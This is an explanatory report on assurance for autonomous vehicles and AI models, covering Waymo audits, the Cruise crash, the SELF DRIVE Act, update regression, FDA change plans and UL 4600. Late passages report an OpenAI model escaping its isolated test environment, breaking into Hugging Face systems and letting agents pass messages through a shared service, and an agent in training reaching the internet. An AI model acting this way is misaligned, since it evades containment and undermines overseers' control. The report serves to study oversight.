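To assess the safety case programme, the auditors read Waymo's policies on how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the whole process. They interviewed team members to check that people followed those policies. They concluded that the programme adhered to a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

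Remote assistance staff provide information when a car's software requests it in an unusual situation. TÜV SÜD reviewed their training and day-to-day practice, watched the operation on site for several days, and again found that Waymo followed the consortium's best practice.

In both cases the auditors examined how Waymo works, with the aim, according to its chief safety officer, of verifying "our methods and processes". A company could have a sound procedure for reviewing evidence and still accept weak evidence that its cars will stop for school buses. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about military audits. Waymo's announcement gives favourable conclusions and quotations from both companies but no audit report, so a reader cannot learn which parts of the safety case the auditors sampled, or whether they found problems that Waymo then corrected.

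An earlier review had the same limits. Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD had validated its programme for working with police and fire crews against industry best practices. The company's head of safety best practices also said that Waymo had spent years informing such practices, so the auditor was partly measuring Waymo against criteria Waymo had helped to shape. The Department of Transportation was still concerned about interference with emergency crews in July 2026, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The review may well have improved Waymo's training and manuals, but its findings could not be used to predict how often a car would block a fire engine.

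### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

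Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played them a video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had intended to rely on the video alone to show what had happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, but none of them mentioned it aloud in those meetings.

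The DMV received the complete video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It had the power to act on the first day but did not yet know of a reason to. Until the suspension, Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco with software that could have repeated the mistake. The company later recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software.

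Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

A published safety case would not have prevented any of this, because the missing fact concerned one particular crash. A regulator needs the recording itself, promptly and unedited, and preferably from a device the company does not control. NHTSA's research on independent trip recorders could help with this. The crash also weakens the argument for relying on insiders. They had excellent access and knew what had happened, but regulators did not hear it from them.

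### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Some members of Congress want to make the safety case a legal requirement. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February, would bar companies from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle that has one, without first developing a safety case for it. The bill covers systems that can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, but not driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision, such as Tesla's.

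The safety case would have to support the maker's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. Its contents would include:

- the hardware and software, with the sensors, brakes, steering and backups;
- the operational design domain, and how the system drives within it;
- the engineering methods, including every hazard analysis;
- an analysis of safety performance, with the acceptance criteria that the maker used;
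- how the system anticipates and responds to a possible crash;
- how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, obeying traffic law and stopping safely when necessary.

Much of this resembles UL 4600, including the maker's freedom to set its own acceptance criteria. However, the bill does not require an independent assessor, even one from inside the company. The maker would certify that it had completed the safety case and then put the vehicle on sale, as it does now with brakes and headlamps.

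That system works for brakes because NHTSA can buy a car and measure its stopping distance, but a safety case gives the agency an argument to agree or disagree with. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, points out that the competencies depend on words such as "appropriately", "likely" and "relevant", which are hard to reconcile with the 1966 law's requirement for objective standards. If NHTSA rejected a safety case as too weak, the company could reply that nobody had told it how strong the argument had to be.

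The bill would let NHTSA set objective requirements for the contents of a safety case, which Sidley interprets as a power to specify topics but not performance. The February text would also let the agency define or modify the competencies, so it could make them more precise. Congress would first have to correct a drafting error. The safety case must explain how the vehicle meets the competencies "listed in paragraph (5)", but the competencies are in paragraph (4), and paragraph (5) is about a report to Congress.

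### Submission on request

According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), the draft would have required makers to submit their safety cases to NHTSA. The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would require them to do so only when the agency asked.

Michael Brooks (2026), who heads the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, criticized this in testimony on the January draft. He called the safety case "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves" and said they also grade it and never have to hand it in. The last claim is overstated, since NHTSA could demand any safety case it wanted. But if NHTSA usually asked only after a crash, it would read the safety case too late to prevent that crash.

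If companies routinely filed their safety cases with NHTSA, they could not quietly rewrite their assumptions after a crash, because the agency would already hold a dated copy, even if nobody there had read it yet. With every safety case on file, NHTSA could also choose which to read first, but it would still need to hire people who could judge them.

### Limits on the states

Under the bill, a state could not ban the sale of an automated vehicle, or its introduction into interstate commerce, if the maker had developed the required safety case, even if no official had read it. The state also could not require companies to report serious crashes to it.

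Brooks objected that federal law normally displaces state safety rules when the federal government has its own, but that the draft contained no performance standard to replace them. The version introduced in February expressly protects most of the state powers he listed as at risk, including traffic law, registration, inspections, insurance and dealer regulation. It does not expressly protect two others he listed, licensing and crash investigation, both of which California relied on when it dealt with Cruise.

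The practical effect is uncertain, and courts would probably have to settle it. Sidley notes that the restriction covers making and selling vehicles, so states might still regulate vehicles already in use, for instance by revoking an operating licence. That reading would help California, because companies such as Waymo run their own cars as a taxi service and do not sell them to the public.

People hurt by a driverless car could still sue, since the bill preserves common-law liability. Brooks also wanted Congress to ban compulsory arbitration clauses, which a robotaxi company can put in its terms of service. Arbitration is private, so evidence about a fault might never become public even if a passenger won.

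The bill would improve public data in one respect, by requiring makers to report their systems' mileage every quarter for five years. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. Crash reports would be slower than regulators need, though. A maker would have until 30 days after a serious crash or 10 days after hearing of it, whichever was later, while California suspended Cruise 22 days after a crash.

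The reports would also cover only crashes with consequences such as a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian, so they would usually omit failures to stop for school buses. Representative Lori Trahan told the January hearing that Congress needed more data on unexpected stops and how they affect emergency crews, according to Smart Cities Dive. She mentioned a San Francisco blackout during which some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic.

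### Where the bills stand

A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that every Democrat on the panel voted against it, including Debbie Dingell, who had written the draft with Latta but then withdrew her sponsorship. She said she still expected a bipartisan law. The industry's trade association praised the bill for its clear rules, while the National Governors Association raised concerns about state authority.

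The full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement on the bill by June, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed it as in committee in August.

A separate bill covers autonomous trucks and has gone further. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that a different House committee approved by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. Despite the article's title, the full House had not voted on it. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that an autonomous truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one.

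This sets a limit that UL 4600 and the SELF DRIVE Act leave to the maker, although the department would still have to define the human baseline. A committee that included unions, police, insurers, safety advocates and the industry would advise the department. The bill also requires a person on board any truck carrying placarded hazardous materials and any vehicle that mainly carries children.

Transport campaigners have petitioned House Democrats to abandon the truck bill along with the rest of the package, partly because they think it spends too much on roads. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee next year, has refused to start from scratch. Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January, and members would then have to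 reintroduce them.

### State permits

For now, each state decides who may run driverless vehicles on its roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy the vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission separately authorises companies to carry passengers. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides must give the commission a passenger safety plan, and outsiders can formally protest against its application. Waymo said in a filing with the commission that it was providing more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas.

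At the time of the Cruise crash, California also required companies to report collisions within ten days, and the DMV put the reports on its website. Journalists and city officials could read them without asking the company.

California's regulators could still make mistakes when issuing permits. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco, over objections from the city's fire department. The crash happened less than eight weeks later. But a regulator that issues a permit can also withdraw it, so the DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road without first proving in court that they had a defect.

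Texas has moved some way towards this model. Under its new law, a company needs authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, which relies largely on the company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. The department can suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported the change after one Waymo car tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way and another drove into floodwater.

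Driverless vehicles still face opposition elsewhere. Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, reports that on 12 November a committee of the council in Washington, D.C. killed a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes public wariness and lawsuits over driverless trucks.

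Companies dislike meeting different rules in each state, and those whose trucks cross the country have a good reason to want one set. But regulators can learn from the differences. If Texas relies on company statements and California collects detailed reports, researchers could eventually compare how quickly each state notices a faulty vehicle, provided that both states record what they knew and when.

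### Boards to set standards for AI audits

Developers of general-purpose AI models also have to decide who may examine their work and what those people may publish. Outside evaluators of these models depend on what the developers let them see, as UL Solutions' assessors do under UL 3115.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that writing more audit standards could do harm, because standards from several organisations would be inconsistent and fall behind the technology, and developers could ignore them. They propose a permanent board to develop and update audit methods, and want auditors to examine the whole development process as well as the finished model. They draw on fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and financial accounting.

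Such a board might work like the one that oversees auditors in accounting. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them. The companies still choose and pay their auditors.

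An AI board could similarly repeat part of the work in a sample of finished audits, like the second round of measurements in Gujarat. This would be harder than it is for an accounting board, because accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, while evaluators have not agreed on how to measure whether a model is safe. Many of the people qualified to sit on the board would also have worked for the companies in question, or would hope to. The board could begin with rules that need no agreed measure of safety, such as requiring auditors to disclose their fees, the access they received and anything the developer removed from their report.

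### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. One was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

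OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms give an evaluator some advantages of an employee and some of an outsider. At Cruise, over 100 people knew about the dragging, and an embedded evaluator who could read internal messages might have found out within hours. The evaluator could then have told the public, using a right to publish that the company could not veto. TÜV SÜD's interviews and site visit at Waymo gave it much less chance of finding something the company had not planned to show.

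The value of the right to publish depends on what the developer redacts. A developer has a fair claim to remove details of a training method, or instructions that would help someone misuse a model, but it could also be tempted to call an embarrassing test result confidential. Readers can judge the redactions better if the evaluator marks each one and states whether the missing text would change the conclusion. Delays matter most around a release, because a warning published a month after the model cannot help anyone decide whether to use it during that month.

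The agreed scope matters for the same reason. If a company asks an evaluator to look only at one kind of risk, a favourable report on that risk gives no information about the others. METR now works with both companies, so its staff may be able to tell whether one company's terms let them see less than the other's.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, officials who work full time inside large banks. American bank examiners work for the government, so a bank cannot end their access, and their agencies can order the bank to change its practices. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. However, METR can publish its reports, whereas the law keeps most of what bank examiners find confidential.

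## Whether an approval survives retraining and updates

Even an assessor with full access and a right to publish examines only one version of a product. A certification mark on a toaster covers every toaster of that model because the factory keeps making the same design. But a delivery robot's maker may retrain its detector every month, and within a year the robots could be running software that no assessor has examined. UL Solutions limits a UL 3115 certificate to a single version, so each new release raises the question of whether the old approval is still meaningful.

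### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A frozen model stops changing when its training ends. All 40 of the delivery company's robots run the same frozen detector, so a test on one robot applies to the others, and the company can keep a copy of the detector for an assessor. If the company retrains it every month, it produces a series of frozen models and can test each one before release.

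A continually learning model changes while in use. Two identical robots would differ after a week on different streets, and results from a test on Monday might not apply to either by Friday. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls such models "learning AI" and frozen models "learned AI". A company can make learning AI easier to assess by restricting what the product may learn. If a robot can adjust its choice of route but not its detector, an assessor can test the most extreme routes it could choose.

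Most regulated products avoid the problem of models that keep changing after approval. Makers of medical devices generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after approval. In practice, the difficulty therefore usually arises when a new frozen model replaces a tested one.

### How a small retraining breaks a tested behaviour

Suppose the robot's detector gives each object two marks out of ten, one for brightness and one for how clearly its outline looks like a vehicle. It multiplies each mark by a weight and reports an approaching vehicle if the total is 100 or more. Sunlight reflected in a shop window keeps setting it off, so the robot waits at the kerb for nothing. The engineers add photographs of shop windows and retrain, which moves each weight by two:

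| Object | Brightness | Outline | Old total (8 × brightness + 6 × outline) | New total (6 × brightness + 8 × outline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 10 | 108 | 116 |
| Shop window in the sun | 10 | 4 | 104 | 92 |
| Motorcycle with its headlight on | 9 | 5 | 102 | 94 |

The new detector correctly ignores the window and is more confident about the car, but it misses the motorcycle, which the old one detected. The retraining used no photographs of motorcycles. It affected the motorcycle because the detector uses the same two weights for both the motorcycle and the window, and the two were alike in the one respect that the training adjusted. A real detector has millions of weights, so such side effects are much harder to predict.

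Engineers look for such damage with regression tests, which repeat old tests on new software to check that nothing has got worse. The company could run the new detector overnight on the sensor recordings from its 3,000 staged approaches. If the recordings include a motorcycle like this one, the test will reveal the fault. Comparing the two versions case by case helps to expose new mistakes, because the average still improves when a new version corrects 30 mistakes and makes 10 others.

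A regression test cannot find a fault in a situation that the old tests left out. It can also miss a rare one by luck. If an update makes the detector miss one vehicle in 2,000, the chance that 3,000 independent approaches all go well is:

(1 − 1/2,000)^3,000 ≈ 22%

With twelve updates like that in a year, two or three would probably get through. The evidence also doesn't build up from one version to the next, so twelve detectors that each passed 3,000 approaches do not provide 36,000 approaches' worth of evidence about the thirteenth.

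A recording also shows only what the sensors detected from the robot's position at the time. If the new software makes the robot leave the kerb a second earlier, the engineers need a simulator or another day on the test road to find out what happens next.

### Change analysis and indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600 calls for the maker to analyse what each change affects and to keep the safety case up to date. If the claims are arranged in a tree, an engineer can mark every piece of evidence that depends on the changed part. Retraining the detector puts the 3,000 staged approaches in doubt, but not the timed crossings with a full load or the forecast check for snow. The company can repeat the doubtful tests and reuse the rest. This is much cheaper than starting again, but it works only if the engineer traces the effects far enough. For example, a planner that uses the detector's output may behave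 differently even if the planner itself hasn't changed.

No safety analysis can anticipate everything, and a product's surroundings can change even when its software doesn't. According to Ratiu and colleagues, continuous updates, unforeseen changes in the surroundings and rare situations can all invalidate a safety case. UL 4600 therefore also requires safety performance indicators.

ANSI/UL 4600 defines safety performance indicators broadly, as performance measurements specifically related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that they include leading measurements, such as how often a single sensor fails to detect pedestrians, and lagging ones, such as collisions. It warns against using the term for ordinary performance figures such as ride smoothness. A useful check is whether a bad reading would make a claim in the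 safety case false.

The delivery company could build an indicator in this way:

1. **Claim.** The robot detects approaching vehicles at 106 metres or more, with no more than one failure in 1,000.
2. **Measurement.** Count the vehicles that a robot first detects closer than 106 metres. A robot can't log a vehicle it never detected, so staff also watch video from a random sample of crossings.
3. **Threshold.** The 40 robots work about 8,300 hours a month and meet roughly one approaching vehicle an hour. At the claimed limit there would be about eight failures a month. The company sets the alarm at 16.
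4. **Response.** When the alarm sounds, the robots stop crossing roads until engineers have found the cause.

If failures occur independently and the detector is exactly at its limit, chance alone will set off the alarm in about 1% of months. If an update triples the failure rate, the alarm has about a 98% chance of sounding in the first month. If the rate only doubles, the chance is about 60%. A lower threshold would catch more bad updates but would also halt the fleet more often when the detector is within its limit, so the company has to justify its choice of threshold to the assessor.

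Companies often send an update to a few machines first. A fault that appears in one crossing out of ten would show up within hours, but such a trial gives weak evidence about rare failures. Four robots would meet about 190 vehicles in a week, and even if the update tripled the rate of late or missed detections, the robots would more likely than not detect every vehicle in time.

After an alarm, the company may find that the detector has got worse, or that a new delivery firm has brought many unusually small electric vans into the town. Either way, the claim is false, and the company has to change the robot, its operational design domain, or the claim along with everything that depends on it. Raising the threshold to 30 would stop the alarm without reducing the danger.

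### UL 5500 and the delivery of an update

UL has a separate standard, UL 5500, for software delivered over a network. According to ANSI's *Standard for Safety for Remote Software Updates* (2023), it applies to software that influences safety and compliance with the product's own standard, and it covers the update's compatibility with the hardware. That requirement would be relevant if the company sent its newest brake software to an older robot with different brakes. According to a summary on the personal site malavd, the standard also covers authenticating the update and checking that it arrived intact.

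These checks matter because attackers may pose as a product's maker to get into it. UL Standards & Engagement's *Standards Matter* gives this risk as a reason for the standard, which applies to many kinds of product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission lists the standard as voluntary in *Internet of Things (IoT) / Connected Products*.

UL 5500 does not cover the software development lifecycle, so a manufacturer could comply fully with it and still install a detector that misses motorcycles. The product's own standard has to address the quality of the new software.

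### Changes approved in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. Normally, the maker needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews in advance the change and how the maker will test it, and the maker can then release the update without another application.

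The plan has three parts, which the agency describes in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and keeps in the August 2025 issue:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and the performance it expects from them.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It includes the pass marks, and the maker has to link each planned change to the tests that cover it.
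- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep those risks under control.

An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance is not. If an update misses its pass mark, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Selling a device that departs from the plan would generally break federal law. The FDA also recommends telling users on the label that the device has such a plan, since an update may change how well the device performs.

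One example is Fibresolve, software from the American company Imvaria that analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, before they resort to a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024 together with a change plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

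*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Imvaria staff took part in the study. The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it identifies) and more than 80% specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly rules out). Version 2 also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance.

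| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, since neither interval reaches −10. It diagnosed six more patients correctly than version 1, and the two versions disagreed on ten, so it must have corrected eight answers and got two wrong that version 1 had right. Both intervals extend below zero, so one of the two new errors involved a patient with the disease and the other a patient without it. The update was probably worth having, but a doctor who had relied on version 1 would have lost a correct diagnosis.

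The 10-point margin is generous, amounting to about eight of the 83 sick patients. If a maker compared each version only with the one before, four updates that each lost three points could all pass and lose 12 points in total. Fibresolve's plan guards against this by holding every version to the original targets, although a fall in sensitivity from 41% to 31% would still meet those targets as written. Reusing the 300 patients for versions 3 and 4 is another risk, because the developers will gradually learn what works on those scans.

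Of the 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The method suits a maker who knows what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European plans to adopt the idea, points out that makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee their changes when they apply. A driverless car company would have the same trouble, because it could hardly plan a correction for a fault it had not yet discovered.

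### Waymo's school-bus recall

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because the vehicles sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an update that broke a behaviour nobody meant to change.

Waymo's software already had a feature to stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo said this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

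To find the danger, an engineer had to trace the predictions to the feature that used them, and then to the claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus. An engineer who listed only the claims about prediction would have missed it. A regression test could also have missed it, because some of the cars stopped and then set off again. A test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a success.

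Waymo had rolled the release out widely by mid-September, and its field monitoring picked up the first known case of the fault on 22 September. In October, engineers studying a rise in such events identified the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and all the affected vehicles had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last for an event on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

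Whether the update worked is harder to establish. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* cites the Austin school district as saying that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the recalled fault, so at least eight of Austin's 20 apparently had another cause. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its updates, though some cars did not have the correction until 17 November.

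NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a later case, in which the recalled fault may have had no part. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A test of the corrected software alone would not have caught this problem, but an indicator that counted every illegally passed bus would have. The item assessed under UL 4600 also includes the remote staff.

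In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The August software was in wide use for about nine school weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, and about 35 school weeks followed before the inquiry. Most incidents could therefore have come after the correction even if they had become less frequent. For example, if NHTSA's count extends to the start of the inquiry, 40 incidents before the correction and 60 after would mean that the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 1.7.

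Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) examined the filing and found that the agency had marked the total as confidential. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and acts on it.

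The fix therefore did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, though it may have removed the particular fault it was written for. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can have confidence the next time a company says "it's fixed". His rough estimate is that the cars broke school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Human drivers pass school buses too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. But unlike one driver's bad habit, Waymo's fault was installed in the whole fleet.

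### How often to reassess

Some people want a fresh assessment of every version. The SELF DRIVE bill would have NHTSA require a safety case for each version of a driving system, although nobody outside the company would have to read it. Waymo's August release supports their view, because its change to prediction did not look like a change to how the cars treat school buses. But assessment takes time. If an outside assessor had needed three months to approve the November correction, the cars would have had to drive with the known fault or stay off the road until February.

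Reassessment can also discourage improvement. In the European Union, a significant change to a medical device may require a new assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* links the cost of reassessment to manufacturers' habit of selling models that never change. These models can become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

Others would reassess only large changes. This saves effort, but somebody has to decide what counts as large, and the amount of altered code is a poor measure. In the detector example, changing two weights by two each made the robot fail to detect a motorcycle. It makes more sense to judge a change by which claims it puts in doubt. An assessor could let the company repeat its own tests when a change affects only parcel tracking, and insist on reviewing any change that affects the claim about vehicles.

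Relying on monitoring allows the fastest updates. It works best for faults that are frequent and seldom harmful, because the company gets many warnings before anyone is hurt. The school-bus fault was like that, though it was partly luck that no child was hit. Monitoring is a poor defence against a fault that causes one fatal crash in 50 million miles, which might not show up in a fleet until several versions later. Monitoring also depends on counting the right thing. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in a model's accuracy, because makers don't have to report one.

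A company that finds a fault can restrict how its product operates while it works on new software, rather than leave the fault in place or rush out an update. When Waymo's cars drove into standing water in 2026, the company restricted where and when they could operate in bad weather and updated its maps while it developed a fix, according to NHTSA. An assessor can check such a restriction much faster than a retrained model. In the school bus case, Waymo could have kept its cars away from bus routes during the few hours a day when children were getting on and off, and taken longer to test its fix.

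## Applying the approach to general-purpose AI models

Waymo can keep its cars away from school-bus routes because it controls where they drive. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has much less control over how people use it. The UL 4600 committee wrote its standard for vehicles and similar machines, but UL (2021) suggested to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the approach could cover more of what makes AI trustworthy.

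An invented example helps show how far the approach applies. A pharmacy chain buys access to a language model and builds an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The model's developer also offers it to the public as a general chatbot.

### UL 4600's demands, one by one

UL 4600 requires the maker to define the item, which the pharmacy can do. The pharmacy's item includes the model, the chain's written instructions to it, the database of medicines it consults and the pharmacists who take over difficult questions. Defining the item is harder for the developer, because customers connect the model to tools the developer has never seen. A model that can only write text is a different item from the same model with a web browser and access to a company's payments.

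A wide boundary is still useful to the developer. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents that should have been separate used these files to exchange messages. The model also reached the internet through that service. Engineers who examined only the model would have left out the package service, but UL 4600's item includes support systems.

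The pharmacy's operational design domain is easier to write than to enforce. The chain can limit its assistant to questions about adults' use of the medicines it sells. But a parent can ask about a dose for "someone who weighs 14 kg", and a filter for the word "child" will miss it. UL recommended considering "hard limits" for AI systems that approach the edge of their domain. The pharmacy could use ordinary code to send every question that mentions a body weight below 40 kg to a pharmacist. The general chatbot has no comparable domain, because its developer can forbid certain uses but otherwise invites people to ask about anything.

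The method of listing hazards carries over to general-purpose AI models, though most of UL 4600's own entries concern roads, weather and machinery. OpenAI (2026) says its governance framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These categories are much less specific than UL 4600's prompt about black tyre treads on a black road, but incidents can supply more specific prompts. Since July, for example, any developer has had reason to ask whether its separate agents could exchange messages through a shared service. In September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and each report could become a new prompt.

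UL 4600 lets the maker set the acceptable level of risk, and AI developers also set their own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The pharmacy could set a limit, such as one dangerous answer in 10,000, and compare it with its pharmacists' error rate. A developer cannot do the same for biological attacks, because they are too rare to give a usable rate.

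The pharmacy chain can also test the learned part. If pharmacists check the answers to 3,000 typical questions and find none dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about one in 1,000. At 50,000 questions a week, that could still mean about 50 dangerous answers a week, so the chain needs more tests or a pharmacist's check on the riskiest answers.

A typical question is much harder to define for the general chatbot. The calculation also assumes that questions arrive roughly at random, but somebody who wants help with a crime will rephrase the request until it works. AMLAS, the York method for learned components, also fits poorly. A team using it starts from a defined task and works out what the training data must contain, whereas developers first train a language model on text about almost everything.

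Field indicators also work well for general-purpose models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests and answers directly, which is easier than counting the vehicles a robot failed to detect. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. That one message would have disproved any claim in a safety case that no model in training could reach the internet. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lose most of this evidence because other people run the model on their own machines.

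Developers can also meet UL 4600's requirement for an independent assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organisations now evaluate models from inside the company. In September, OpenAI also backed two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. An assessor can compare the pharmacy's safety case with the assistant's stated use, but for the general model, the assessor must first find out which uses the safety case is supposed to cover.

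### Khlaaf's argument

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has led audits of safety-critical software, thinks this problem undermines most attempts to assess general-purpose models. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, a 2023 comment to a US government agency, Khlaaf argues that an auditor should verify a claim for which somebody can hold the developer accountable. A benchmark score is only evidence for such a claim. For example, a score of 90% on a pharmacy exam does not by itself show that a model can advise customers, who may leave out much of what a pharmacist needs to know.

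A safety claim also holds only under stated conditions. Developers of general-purpose models state few, and Khlaaf argues that the number of possible applications makes evaluating the risk "intractable". How much risk people should tolerate also depends on the use. An invented fact does no harm in a bedtime story but could kill a pharmacy customer. Khlaaf wants legislatures and regulators to help set limits on risk, because otherwise the public implicitly accepts whatever limits the developers choose.

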